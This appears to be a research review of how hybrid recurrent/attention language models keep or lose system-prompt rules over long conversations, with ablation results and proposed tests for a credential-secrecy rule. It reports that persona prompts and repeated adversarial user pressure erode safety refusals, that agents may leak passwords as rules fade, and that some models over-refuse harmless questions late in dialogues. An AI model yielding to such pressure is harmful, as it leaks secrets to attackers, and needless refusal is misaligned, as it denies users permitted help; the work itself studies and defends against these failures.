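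*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) explains why so few heads matter. It describes retrieval as two steps, Gather and Aggregate. In a multiple-choice question, a Gather head condenses each option into the last token of its line. At the end of the prompt, an Aggregate head in a later layer reads these tokens and selects the option that fits. Both attention and recurrent models develop such heads, but recurrent layers focus less sharply and need more of them.

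Zamba2-7B, a hybrid with about six Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer, relies on attention for the second step. When Bick and colleagues disabled nine of its attention heads at the final token only, accuracy on MMLU fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy stayed at about 70% on tests that score the full text of an answer instead of its letter, so the model still had the knowledge but could no longer match it to the right letter.

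The team had chosen those nine heads because they mattered for MMLU, so a large drop was likely. This objection applies less to a second experiment, in which the team ranked heads by their effect on a separate dictionary task. Disabling the top 30 cut Zamba2-7B's MMLU score from 65.1% to 54.0%, and disabling 60 cut it to 36.2%. In Llamba-8B, a purely recurrent model, disabling 30 heads lowered the score by less than three points.

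The wording of a task also affects how much it depends on these heads. With 20 of them disabled, Llama-3.1-8B, an attention model, lost 35 points on a set of science questions in conversational form but under 8 points on the standard version. Testing a rule only with multiple-choice questions could therefore give a different result from testing it in conversation.

### What the recurrent layers contribute

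Michalak and Abreu conclude that recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval in hybrid models. Later experiments contradict this, although they confirm that attention does most of the retrieval.

One way a recurrent block contributes is by building the query that attention uses for lookup. Zeng and colleagues measured how much this query depends on the block they transplanted. When they computed the query without that block but left the keys alone, the attention layer's preference for the right entry fell from 5.45 to 1.36 on a logarithmic scale. Computing the keys without the block reduced it only to 4.80. The information came from the block's recurrent state. When they copied in the state from another prompt just before the final token, the answer was redirected in 99% of cases.

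This job is spread more widely in the largest models tested. In Qwen3.5-27B, redirecting the answer required transplanting five recurrent blocks together, which worked 98% of the time, yet removing all five left accuracy at 100%. In a 35-billion-parameter model of the same family, which uses 3 billion parameters for each token, removing the three equivalent blocks cut accuracy to 34%. A result from a small hybrid may therefore not hold for larger models in the same family.

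*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) tested whether recurrent layers can also retrieve a fact themselves. Its prompts stated, for example, that a ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, then asked where the ball is. The model has to work out that the owner is Alice before it can look up her location. In the hybrids that alternate recurrent and attention layers, recurrent layers carried "Alice" forward and an attention layer used it to retrieve "garden". In Nemotron-H, attention accounted for 95% of that retrieval step, although only four of the 28 layers that carry context use attention.

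Several recurrent layers come after the last attention layer. Kale and colleagues replaced the memories of these layers with memories from a story in which Alice was in the kitchen, and left everything else unchanged. In four of seven hybrids, this multiplied the odds of "kitchen" against "garden" by 1.3 to 2.7. The effect was largest in Nemotron-H, where it appeared in all 200 stories. When the team rearranged the list of facts, the answer depended on Alice's name, not her position in the list.

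The model's top prediction normally stayed "garden" because attention had already put it well ahead. When the team skipped the last attention layer's contribution at the final token, the replacement memory made "kitchen" overtake "garden" in an additional 22% of the stories for Nemotron-H, and in an additional 1% to 11% for the other three models.

These results are compatible with a retrieval score of 0% without attention, because a test that counts only correct answers can't detect a change in the odds that leaves the model's first choice the same. RecurrentGemma-9B was also one of the three hybrids in which Kale and colleagues found no retrieval without attention. The other two have the same kind of recurrent layer as Nemotron-H, so the architecture does not settle the question. The effect also disappeared in Nemotron-H when the facts were numbers instead of locations.

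A change in the odds could matter a lot for a safety rule. If an agent would otherwise refuse half the time, multiplying the odds of refusal by 2.7 raises the refusal rate to 73%. A tester should therefore record the probability of refusal as well as whether the model refused.

In *Balancing Memory Pathways*, Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026) disabled each kind of layer and measured the loss, which is higher when the model gives the correct text a lower probability. In Qwen3.5, disabling attention raised the loss on retrieval questions by 5.3, and disabling the recurrent layers raised it by 1.5. On ordinary text from books, disabling attention raised the loss by 1.3, and disabling the recurrent layers raised it by 3.7. Borobia and colleagues also found that disabling the recurrent layers had the larger effect on ordinary text. In Falcon-H1-0.5B, perplexity rose from 5.6 to 18 without attention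 and to 295 without the Mamba-2 layers.

Because removing layers has the problems described above, Lee and colleagues also kept every layer running and restricted only how information could pass from the context to the question. Qwen3.5-4B normally answered 30.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 20.2% when only attention could carry information from the context and 5.1% when only the recurrent state could. The contexts averaged 84,000 tokens, close to the length of the agent's logs.

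With attention alone, the model kept 63% of its accuracy on questions whose answers it could copy word for word from the text, and 46% on the others. Recognising "root:hunter2" as a credential is more like the second kind of question.

### How fine-tuning changes recall

Fine-tuning can make a hybrid model depend even more on attention. After Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on question answering, its accuracy rose to 34.6% normally and to 25.0% with attention alone, but stayed at 5.0% with the recurrent state alone. In a text adventure game, the success rate rose from 27% to 78.5% normally, from 6% to 52% with attention alone, and only from 2.5% to 4% with the recurrent state alone.

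The team then added training passes that blocked attention to the earlier context. This raised accuracy with the recurrent state alone to 22.8% and normal accuracy to 38.5%. The first gain may partly reflect practice, since the test blocked attention in the same way. The rise in normal accuracy suggests that the model also made better use of its recurrent memory. The same training might help a hybrid model retain its system prompt, but Lee and colleagues did not test this.

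If further training damages attention, relying on it is a problem. In *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four hybrids on step-by-step (chain-of-thought) solutions to mathematics problems. The models were Jet-Nemotron-2B and three sizes of HypeNet, all converted from existing attention models. They improved at mathematics, but most became worse at finding an item planted in a long text.

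The table gives accuracy on the middle of three difficulty levels. "Repaired" means the attention layers' query and key weights were reset to their values from before fine-tuning.

| Model | 128,000 tokens: before | After | Repaired | 256,000 tokens: before | After | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet-Nemotron-2B | 61% | 21% | 22% | 22% | 12% | 8% |
| HypeNet-2B | 88% | 48% | 83% | 56% | 42% | 41% |
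| HypeNet-5B | 97% | 91% | 97% | 93% | 84% | 85% |
| HypeNet-9B | 72% | 17% | 44% | 67% | 9% | 20% |

The damage depended on distance. At 32,000 tokens, the same fine-tuning raised HypeNet-9B's accuracy from 64% to 89%. On the easiest level, every model still scored at least 98% at every length. A developer who checked only short contexts or easy items would have missed the damage.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the damage to how worked solutions are written. Each step depends mostly on the steps just before it, so the training signal that reaches the attention scores comes mainly from nearby tokens. They prove that this signal shrinks exponentially with distance if the reasoning moves between a finite number of hidden states and each state depends only on the previous one. The second condition is a simplification, since real solutions often refer back to earlier steps.

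The repair gives more direct evidence of where the damage is. In HypeNet-2B at 128,000 tokens, restoring the query and key weights raised accuracy from 48% to 83%, whereas restoring the value weights lowered it to 37%. The attention layers could still pass on the information but had become worse at finding it. The repair usually reduced mathematical ability only slightly, but it did not help every model at the longest distance, as the table shows.

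Other kinds of fine-tuning had different effects. Ordinary instruction tuning raised HypeNet-9B's accuracy at 256,000 tokens from 67% to 78%, while chain-of-thought training on programming problems lowered it to 22%. In HypeNet-5B, the same programming data raised accuracy on the hardest level at that length from 75% to 91%, although the paper's text describes this result as a loss that the repair recovered. Zhou and colleagues did not fine-tune hybrids trained from scratch, such as Qwen3.5. An operator who fine-tunes any hybrid should still repeat the long-context tests at the full distance the agent will face.

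### Layer tests that measure obedience

The experiments above measure recall, question answering or success at games. Afendulev and colleagues appear to be the only researchers to have cut off one kind of memory in hybrids and then scored whether the models still followed an instruction. Besides the French example, they tested personas such as a pirate or a detective, and they repeated both tests in nine hybrids. The table shows the share of answers that followed the instruction for five of them.

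| Model | Language: both memories | Recurrent only | Attention only | Persona: both memories | Recurrent only | Attention only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 97% | 70% | 1% | 69% | 49% | 14% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99% | 83% | 8% | 74% | 66% | 31% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 94% | 77% | 0% | 99% | 80% | 14% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 94% | 79% | 1% | 71% | 28% | 6% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 96% | 41% | 25% | 80% | 18% | 33% |

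In all nine models, the recurrent state alone was almost useless for exact recall, scoring 0–2%, but it usually mattered more than attention for obedience. The exceptions were the Falcon-H1 models with 7 and 34 billion parameters, which kept the persona better through attention, slightly in one case and clearly in the other. In the 34-billion model, attention alone also preserved a quarter of language compliance. Falcon-H1's side-by-side design may be the reason, but the smallest version has the same design and behaves more like Qwen3.5.

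Afendulev and colleagues also warn of a software fault that could ruin such a test. Many public implementations use a restored recurrent state only when the next input is a single token. If the tester supplies the whole question at once, the software discards the state without warning, and the model behaves as though its recurrent layers had kept nothing. The tester can catch this by checking that restoring the state changes the model's output probabilities. In one model, the change was exactly zero until the team fed in the question one token at a time.

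Two other studies come close to measuring obedience by layer. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) moved weights between models to find which layers produce trained refusals, which do not depend on a rule in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues measured instruction following on the IFEval benchmark before and after restoring the query and key weights. Instruction tuning had raised HypeNet-5B's score from 12.0 to 26.6, and restoring the weights left it at 26.6. The improvement therefore did not depend on changes to how attention searches the context, although this result is weak evidence about rules given 100,000 tokens earlier.

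A safety rule may depend on both the recurrent state and attention. A general tendency to withhold secrets resembles a persona, which depended more on the recurrent state in most of these hybrids. The details of a rule resemble dictionary entries, which the models could retrieve only through attention. Suppose the agent must protect the password of one account, "svc-backup", but may share the others. If the recurrent layers lost their trace of the rule, the agent might recite the rule correctly and still paste the password. If attention no longer reached the rule, the agent might stay cautious but protect the wrong account, or refuse to share anything. Nobody appears to have tested either prediction.

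A tester could find which layers carry the instruction by adapting the experiment in which Afendulev and colleagues combined memories from two contexts. The agent reads the same logs twice, first under a rule that keeps credentials secret but allows hostnames, then under a rule that keeps hostnames secret but allows credentials. The tester then combines the attention cache from the first run with the recurrent state from the second and asks for a log line that contains both a password and a hostname. If the agent withholds the password, it is following the attention cache, and if it withholds the hostname, it is following the recurrent state. As a control, the tester combines the cache and state from the same run. Repeating the test with 100, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens of logs would show whether the relative influence of the two memories changes with distance from the rule.

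The first run's cache may contain traces of the rule left by the recurrent layers, because the model computes the cache entry for each log line from a hidden state those layers have already altered. To distinguish these traces from the rule's own entries, the tester can first swap only the cache entries for the rule's tokens and then only those for the logs. A simpler check is to hide just the rule's tokens from attention while the agent answers, as Michalak and Abreu did with their planted sentence. If the agent still protects the password, it does not need to attend to those tokens.

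## Measuring drift in behaviour over long conversations

A tester who knows which layers carry the rule still has to check whether the agent obeys it at the end of a long conversation. The obvious method is to test the agent at several points in the conversation and plot how often it follows the rule. This plot measures drift, but it measures fading only if nothing else changes as the conversation grows. Usually the topic changes, the user makes new demands, and the agent's own replies become part of its context.

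Researchers have used several methods, which differ mainly in where the text between the instruction and the test comes from.

| Text before the test | What the method holds constant | What still changes with length |
|---|---|---|
| Two chatbots talking to each other | The test question | The other chatbot's influence, the model's own replies |
| Saved dialogues cut at several points | The test questions and the user's messages | The model's own replies, the number of topics |
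| Replies written by the tester | Whether earlier replies obeyed the instruction | The number of examples of obeying or disobeying |
| Real work sessions, compared with filler | The length of the text | The kind of content |
| A user who keeps pressing for something harmful | The user's goal | Pressure, repetition, earlier concessions |

### Two chatbots in conversation

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other. One copy played the user and the other the agent, and each had its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French". After eight rounds, the researchers returned to each round in the transcript, replaced the user's message with a fixed test question, and had the agent answer again. A short program then scored the answer from 0 to 1, for example by estimating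 the probability that it was in French. The test answers never entered the conversation, so they could not affect later rounds.

Each of the benchmark's 100 system prompts sets a language, a character, an answer format, a way of answering multiple-choice questions or some facts to remember. In 200 conversations between chatbots given randomly paired prompts, Llama-2-chat-70B followed its own prompt less and less over eight rounds. GPT-3.5 did better, but its score still fell by 10%.

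The agent also began to follow the simulated user's instruction. If the simulated user had been told to be joyful, its cheerful messages filled the context and the agent became more cheerful too. An agent could imitate recent text like this even if it had retained its own prompt perfectly. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the test with an empty system prompt for the simulated user, and concluded that the competing instruction did not cause the drift. But the simulated user's messages still came from another copy of the same model, writing in its default style.

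Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates on controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, the two settled into a style typical of that model, whatever the topic and even when neither had a side to defend. When two different models debated, each shifted towards the other's style, though not equally. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. A fall in compliance in a conversation between two copies may therefore come partly from the shift towards the model's typical style.

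Li and colleagues suspected that the agent's attention to its prompt was weakening, so they tracked the share of attention that one head of Llama-2-7B gave to the system prompt over 12 conversations. The share stayed almost level while the agent was writing a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If simple dilution were the cause, the share would have declined smoothly with every new token, whoever wrote it.

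Their explanation is geometric. In a simplified Transformer, the model's own tokens stay within the narrow range of directions set by its prompt. A user's tokens can point outside that range and widen it, so the prompt accounts for a smaller part. If this is right, 100,000 tokens of server logs should weaken the prompt's influence more than 100,000 tokens of the agent's own writing. The evidence is thin because it comes from a single attention head, and the researchers note that they showed only that the drift and the loss of attention occur together.

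Their remedy, split-softmax, raises the prompt's share of attention in every head. If the system prompt receives a share π, the method replaces it with

π^k, where k is between 0 and 1

and scales down the attention on all other tokens so that the total is still 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 1% becomes 10%, and a share of 25% becomes 50%. The method needs no retraining.

Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with repeating the system prompt before the user's messages and with classifier-free guidance, which runs the model with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. With all three methods, accuracy on the MMLU exam fell as the model followed the system prompt more closely. For the same loss of accuracy, split-softmax matched or beat the other two. It helped most early in the conversation, while repeating the prompt worked better in later turns.

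Split-softmax cannot work in a purely recurrent model, which has no attention weights to change. In a hybrid model, it might have little effect because it would act only on the attention layers. Afendulev and colleagues found that compliance with language and persona instructions depended mostly on the recurrent state in most of the hybrids they tested.

### Saved dialogues cut at ten points

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) object that conversations between two models mix the effect of length with the effect of the models on each other. They replaced the second model with a fixed list of 102 user messages. The remaining model received a persona, such as the vampire Lestat, in its system prompt and answered the messages one by one. The researchers saved the dialogue, chose ten evenly spaced points from start to end, and placed the dialogue up to each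 point before the questions of standard test sets. This method, which they call dialogue conditioning, shows how a model answers the same question after no conversation, after about 11 rounds, after about 22, and so on.

The researchers used some dialogues made up of interview questions that invited the model to answer in character ("What is your favorite book or author?") and others made up of ordinary requests from real users, such as one for a shortbread recipe. They ran each model through both kinds with eight personas and again with no persona, and repeated every dialogue with the messages in a different order.

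The seven models were two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama-Nemotron, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model's longest dialogue was between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, which is close to the length of our agent's logs. All the dialogues fitted within the models' context windows, so the persona always remained in the text.

The personas faded as the dialogues went on. The models' replies matched the character's knowledge and style less well, and they stepped out of character more often. On a personality questionnaire, their answers moved from the character's traits towards those of the same model with no persona. They also answered questions about the character's life and expertise less well. Larger models declined less, but the decline was significant even in the largest.

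In the replies during the dialogue, the decline was steeper with ordinary requests than with interview questions. This held when the researchers compared dialogues with the same number of tokens, so length alone does not explain the difference. Interview questions keep reminding the model of its role, unlike requests for recipes or the logs an agent might spend hours reading.

The researchers tested safety with XSTest, a set of 450 questions in which some are harmful and others only sound harmful ("How do I kill a python script?"). At the start of the dialogue, models with a persona answered more of the harmful questions than the same models without one. As the dialogue went on, their refusal rate on harmful questions rose towards that of the models without a persona. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, at first answered a question about how to hurt someone but refused after 102 rounds.

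In the interview dialogues, the models also refused more of the harmless questions. When playing the witch Mary Sibley, the same Gemma model at first helped to stage a massacre for a television show but later refused.

The version without a persona went through equally long dialogues, so it provides a baseline for the effects of conversation length. Late in the dialogues of ordinary requests, the quality of answers to general instructions fell both with and without a persona. That part of the decline is a general effect of long conversations, not of forgetting the persona.

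The method does not show whether drift comes from distance from the instructions or from the model's own earlier replies. If the persona weakens at round 30, the model may simply imitate its own weaker replies for the remaining 70 or so rounds. The scoring also varied in quality. A language model graded most of the answers, and one of the researchers checked 250 of its ratings. The two agreed on 98% of the refusals they compared but on only 58% of the ratings for general instructions, so the safety result is among the better measured.

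### Returning to the trained default

As their personas faded, the models behaved more and more as they would have with no persona, rather than becoming erratic. By the end of the dialogues, the number of word patterns that distinguished the models with personas from those without had fallen by 41%. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites work from 2024 with a similar finding, that models gradually stopped following constraints set by users and went back to their default responses.

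An instruction moves a model away from its default behaviour, so a model that loses the instruction should move back towards it. The danger depends on whether the instruction is stricter or looser than the default.

| Instruction | Likely behaviour without it | If the instruction fades |
|---|---|---|
| Play a vampire and never break character | Refuses most harmful requests | The persona is lost, and refusals rise |
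| Never help anyone build a weapon | Refuses anyway | Almost nothing changes |
| Never reveal credentials, even to staff | Pastes the log lines that the user asks for | The agent starts to leak passwords |

Luz de Araujo and colleagues give the example of a tutor told to ask students questions instead of giving answers. If the instruction fades, the tutor will start explaining things directly. Its explanations may be correct, but the students no longer get the teaching method the school chose.

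Operators mostly write rules to stop the model from doing something it would otherwise do, so many of their safety rules will resemble the one about credentials. Tests often use requests that any well-trained model refuses, such as help with a weapon. A model could lose the operator's rule completely and still pass such a test. The tester needs a rule that the model regularly breaks when the rule is left out of its instructions.

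The default also sets a limit on how far compliance can fall. Let A be the rate at which the agent withholds the password when it has the rule, and B the rate when it doesn't. The share of the rule's effect that remains at distance d is then

(A_d − B_d) / (A_0 − B_0)

Suppose an agent with a rule against revealing a password withholds it in 98% of tests at the start and in 70% after 100,000 tokens. Without the rule, the agent withholds the password in 40% of tests at the start and in 50% after 100,000 tokens. The rule's effect has fallen from 58 percentage points to 20, so about a third of it remains. A tester who looked only at the fall from 98% to 70% would think most of the effect had survived.

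The example has two values for the default because the default can also change during a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), models with no system prompt held long conversations with a simulated user. Their internal activations moved away from the pattern typical of the trained assistant, especially in conversations about therapy and philosophy. A tester therefore has to run the version without the rule on the same text at every distance.

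### Real sessions compared with filler

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's default behaviour changes during real work. They collected 57 sessions of people using the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. At several points in a session, they copied the context, asked an unrelated question in the copy, such as "What's your favorite programming language?", and then discarded the copy. A model that says in a fresh chat that it has no preferences might answer "Python" after hours of debugging.

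To separate the effect of content from that of length, they also asked each question after meaningless filler with the same number of characters and pattern of turns as the real session. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how well it kept to the usual manner of an AI assistant. The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session.

In a test of 23 models on one long session, 17 had a gap of at least 0.3. The gap was often present at the earliest point measured and did not grow steadily after that. Shuffled sessions and unrelated sessions had about the same effect as the original, so the gap depended on the text being real coding work, not on its length or the history of that particular session. But the contexts were only about 30,000 characters long, or very roughly 7,500 tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about much longer ones.

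The study measures a manner of speaking that the models learned in training, so the change is not the fading of an instruction. Still, real work changed behaviour in most of the models more than filler of the same length did, so tests that use filler may understate drift. Some models also became worse at following the instruction to output a single command with no introduction. A tester who saw only these failures might well have attributed them to forgetting, but the models received the instruction after the session, right when they had to follow it.

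### Earlier replies as examples

The model's own replies are the hardest influence to remove. Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, controlled this influence by supplying the replies themselves. Their benchmark, VerIFY, puts an instruction in the user's first message, such as "Respond in three sentences", and then adds up to 49 turns before the test question. In one version of these conversations, every reply obeys the instruction; in another, every reply breaks it; and in a third, the replies are unchanged from the original dataset.

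The experiment used two Gemma and two Llama 3 models. The content of the earlier replies had a larger effect than how often the instruction appeared. The models usually obeyed after a history of obedient replies and usually disobeyed after a history of violations, even when every user message repeated the instruction. The two smaller models obeyed after an obedient history even if the instruction never appeared, because they had picked up the pattern from the replies.

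Studies in which a model writes its own conversation history are harder to interpret, because once the model breaks a rule, for whatever reason, the history contains an example of breaking it. Compliance will then fall as the conversation gets longer, even if the instruction is as strong in memory as it was at the start.

A second experiment shows how much one violation can matter. Robinette and colleagues filled the history with obedient replies, inserted a single violation, let the model write the next four replies itself, and then asked the test question. The table shows how often Gemma 2 27B complied.

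| Turns | All instructions | Style | Security and alignment | All, with guided attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 84% | 65% | 84% |
| 25 | 34% | 9% | 55% | 85% |
| 50 | 32% | 2% | 58% | 81% |

The model usually recovered from the violation when the instruction was 10 turns back, but almost never recovered in matters of style when it was 25 or 50 turns back, even though the conversation then contained many more obedient replies. Distance may have weakened the instruction just enough for a recent bad example to outweigh it. But the smaller Gemma model showed no such decline and complied in 55–58% of cases at every length. The rules on security and alignment, most of which are prohibitions, held up far better than the rules on style. The next section examines this difference.

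The last column shows the effect of a change to the model's attention layers, called Instruction Guided Attention. Each head computes attention twice, once over the instruction and once over everything else, and then mixes the two results:

output = 0.6 × (result from the instruction) + 0.4 × (result from everything else)

The method keeps the instruction's weight the same however long the conversation becomes. It worked very well in Gemma 2 27B, but in the smaller Gemma it reduced compliance to about 40%, mostly because the model gave evasive answers that ignored the instruction. Like split-softmax, the method needs attention layers.

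Even the 50-turn conversations in Robinette and colleagues' study averaged fewer than 5,000 tokens, while 102 rounds in *Persistent Personas?* could take 110,000. Results by number of turns are therefore hard to compare across studies, and testers should also report distance in tokens. Robinette and colleagues also put their instructions in the user's messages and did not test system prompts, which models may treat differently.

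### Replacing the rule partway through

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (*SEQUOR*, 2026) varied when the instruction arrived. They extracted 1,446 constraints from real conversations, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and built 1,400 conversations of 50 turns around them. They kept only constraints that models broke in at least 70% of their replies when not told to follow them, so that a return to default behaviour would show up as a failure.

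The study tested 11 models. When a model received one constraint at the start, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. With three constraints at the start, it fell by 38%. When the second and third constraints arrived later, it fell by 63%, but that figure compares a first turn with one constraint to a last turn with three, so part of the fall comes from the harder task. Accuracy for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model overall, fell by at most 12% with a single constraint.

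One condition replaced the constraint every ten turns. After each change, average accuracy returned to about its level at the first turn, even at turn 41, so the models could still follow a new instruction late in a long conversation. Accuracy depended on how much had happened since the instruction, as fading predicts. Of the results in this section, this one comes closest to separating fading from a general decline in long contexts.

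It does not separate fading from imitation, because the model's own replies accumulate as the distance from the instruction grows. Accuracy also tended to fall faster after each replacement than it had after the first constraint, possibly because the context by then contained a cancelled constraint and several replies that had obeyed it.

The results are harder to interpret because the researchers dropped the oldest text when a conversation became too long for a model's context window, which in some conditions could remove the instruction itself. They point out that this can't explain everything, because average accuracy still fell by 27% in a condition that mixed additions and replacements, where every active constraint had appeared within the previous 15 turns.

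### Steady decline, levelling off or sudden failure

Most of these studies report a fairly steady decline. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue instead that drift soon levels off. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities of each of three models and those of GPT-4.1 in the same conversation. This divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and increases as they become more different. Over eight turns of a rewriting task and about ten turns of simulated customer service, it fluctuated around a fairly constant level for each model.

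They describe this with a simple equation, in which D_t is the divergence at turn t:

D_{t+1} − D_t = a + b D_t

If b is negative, the divergence tends to fall after it has been high, which they interpret as a force that pulls the model back. The divergence settles where the right-hand side is zero, at −a/b. For Llama-3.1-70B they estimated a = 15.5 and b = −1.05, which gives a level of about 14.8.

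The fit does not establish that such a force exists. If b is exactly −1, the equation becomes D_{t+1} = a, so the next value does not depend on the current one. Random variation around a fixed average would give the same result. All six estimates of b were close to −1 or below it. The data therefore show no clear upward trend in divergence over about ten turns, and they are weak evidence about what would happen over a hundred.

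A slow decline would also be hard to see in such short conversations. If the 26% loss in SEQUOR were spread evenly over 50 turns, only about 4% would occur in the first eight. Divergence from GPT-4.1 is a poor measure of how well a model follows instructions, because two models can follow the same instruction in different words. In the rewriting task, the user also kept adding requests that conflicted with the original instructions, such as asking for a personal anecdote in a formal academic text.

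The curve can level off either because the instruction still has a steady effect or because it has lost all its effect and the model has returned to its default behaviour. Comparing the results with those from the version without the instruction shows which explanation is correct.

A third view is that, within each conversation, the model obeys for many turns and then suddenly stops. Informal exploratory work on one Llama model suggests this, but it covered far too few conversations to settle the matter. The idea is plausible because obedience need not weaken at the same rate as the rule's signal. The single violation in the VerIFY experiment also shows how one failure could lead to many.

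An average over many conversations cannot distinguish these views. Suppose every conversation has a 5% chance of failing at each turn, and each failure is sudden and permanent. The second column below shows the average compliance. The third column shows the average if 60% of conversations cannot fail and the rest have the same 5% chance per turn.

| Turn | All conversations can fail | 60% never fail |
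|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 84% |
| 20 | 36% | 74% |
| 50 | 8% | 63% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 60% |

The second column looks like a steady decline and the third looks like levelling off, although every failure in both was sudden. To tell sudden failure from gradual failure, a tester has to follow individual conversations and sample several answers at each point to detect changes in the probability of obeying.

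The shape of the decline matters to an operator because occasional checks may catch a gradual decline early, but an agent that fails suddenly could pass every check for 90,000 tokens and leak a password soon afterwards. Sudden failure is a particular concern with recurrent layers, since their retention can collapse beyond their longest timescale.

### Pressure from the user

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open-weight models against a simulated user, played by another copy of the same model, that kept pursuing a harmful request. Depending on the model and the request, 85–100% of first replies were safe. The range fell to 38–61% by the sixth reply and 15–44% by the 51st.

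In *Persistent Personas?*, refusals of harmful questions rose over conversations of about 100 rounds. Salmani and Lewis used different models and questions, but the contrast suggests that length alone did not cause the collapse they observed. In their experiment, the repeated requests, the accumulated context and the model's earlier concessions all grew together, and they say that they did not separate these factors. They tested refusals that come from training, so the result concerns the model's default behaviour. An agent may by default be fairly cautious at the start of a conversation and much less cautious after 50 demands for the password.

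### Hardly any recurrent or hybrid models

None of these studies measured how well a model known to be recurrent or hybrid kept to an instruction over a long conversation.

| Study | Models | Longest conversation | Recurrent or hybrid models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Llama 2, GPT-3.5 | 16 turns | None known |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Gemma 3, Qwen3, Llama-Nemotron, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 110,000 tokens | None known |
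| Robinette and colleagues | Gemma, Llama 3 | About 4,900 tokens | None |
| Canaverde and colleagues | 11 models, including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS | 50 turns | None known |
| Dongre and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Qwen2 | About 10 turns | None |
| Ding and colleagues | 23 models from ten organisations | About 30,000 characters | Main results not split by architecture |
| Salmani and Lewis | GPT-OSS, Llama 3.2, Gemma 4 | 101 messages | None |
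| Ko and Geiping | Includes Qwen3.5 and Nemotron 3 Nano | 20 turns | Yes, but no test of obedience |

Llama-Nemotron is an attention model, despite sharing a name with the hybrid Nemotron 3. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* says that Robinette and colleagues' results hold across several model architectures, but the two families they tested, Gemma and Llama, are both attention models. Canaverde and colleagues used a hybrid, Qwen3-Next, to extract their constraints and write the users' questions, but did not test it.

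Dialogue conditioning would be easy to repeat with a recurrent model. The tester can save the model's state at each of the ten cut points and start every test question from a copy, so the model doesn't have to reread the dialogue. With a hybrid model, the tester must also save the attention cache and check that the software restores the recurrent state.

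## Comparing prohibitions with requirements in attention and hybrid models

The security rules in the VerIFY experiment were mostly prohibitions, and they held up well. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) seems to find the opposite, arguing that models increasingly break prohibitions as a conversation grows but keep obeying requirements. If so, the agent that must never reveal credentials would become more likely to reveal them as the conversation grows. The study is also relevant here because two of its 12 models, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron 3 Super, are hybrids.

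### The debugging experiment

In each trial, the model helps engineers investigate why a web application's cache connection timed out. It can read files, run commands and search logs, using tools that return prepared data. At turn 2, the user tells the model to read a file called security_policy.txt and acknowledge its rules. The user then asks for specific checks through turn 5, and after that only tells the model to continue. At the last scored turn, the user requests a detailed summary of the incident, and short programs check the summary against eight rules.

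| Requirements | Prohibitions |
|---|---|
| End every response with the tag AUDIT-OK | Never use bullet points |
| Begin every response with "STATUS:" | Never use markdown headers |
| Include the incident number INC-08453 | Never use code blocks |
| | Never use the first person |
| | Never use the word "however" |

Gamage requested the summary at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, and ran 30 trials for almost every combination of model, turn and version of the experiment. The plain version has only the three basic tools. A second version adds descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all. A third, the padding control, replaces these with 20 similarly structured descriptions of monitoring tools unrelated to cloud operations or security.

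The model receives the rules as the contents of a file. Gamage writes in one place that the system prompt contains them, but the system prompt printed in the paper includes none of them. Developers often train models to give text from tools less authority than an operator's instructions, so the model might have followed the same rules more reliably if they had been in the system prompt.

The 30 trials may also contain less information than 30 different conversations would. Gamage set the temperature to 0, which makes a model always choose its most probable next token. In the plain version, the paper describes nothing that differs between trials of the same model at the same depth, so the variation in the results presumably comes from small numerical differences in the software that runs the models.

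### Results by architecture

Gamage published results for each rule for four models, including both hybrids. NVIDIA's *mistral large 3 675b instruct 2512* lists Mistral Large 3 as a Transformer. Gemma 4 counts as an attention model here because it has no recurrent layers. The "hybrid attention" mentioned in the model card *Gemma 4 31B* means that some attention layers attend only to recent text while others attend to all of it.

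The table shows how often each model obeyed "never use bullet points" in the plain version.

| Model | Kind | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | attention | 73% | 53% | 37% | 33% | 27% | 20% |
| Gemma 4 31B | attention | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | hybrid | 60% | 37% | 30% | 27% | 20% | 10% |
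| Nemotron 3 Super | hybrid | 77% | 43% | 43% | 60% | 50% | 63% |

These results do not separate the models by architecture. Compliance fell by almost the same amount in Mistral and Qwen3.5, 53 and 50 percentage points, but did not fall in the other attention model. Nemotron's compliance moved up and down, and its first and last figures differ by four trials out of 30, which could easily be chance.

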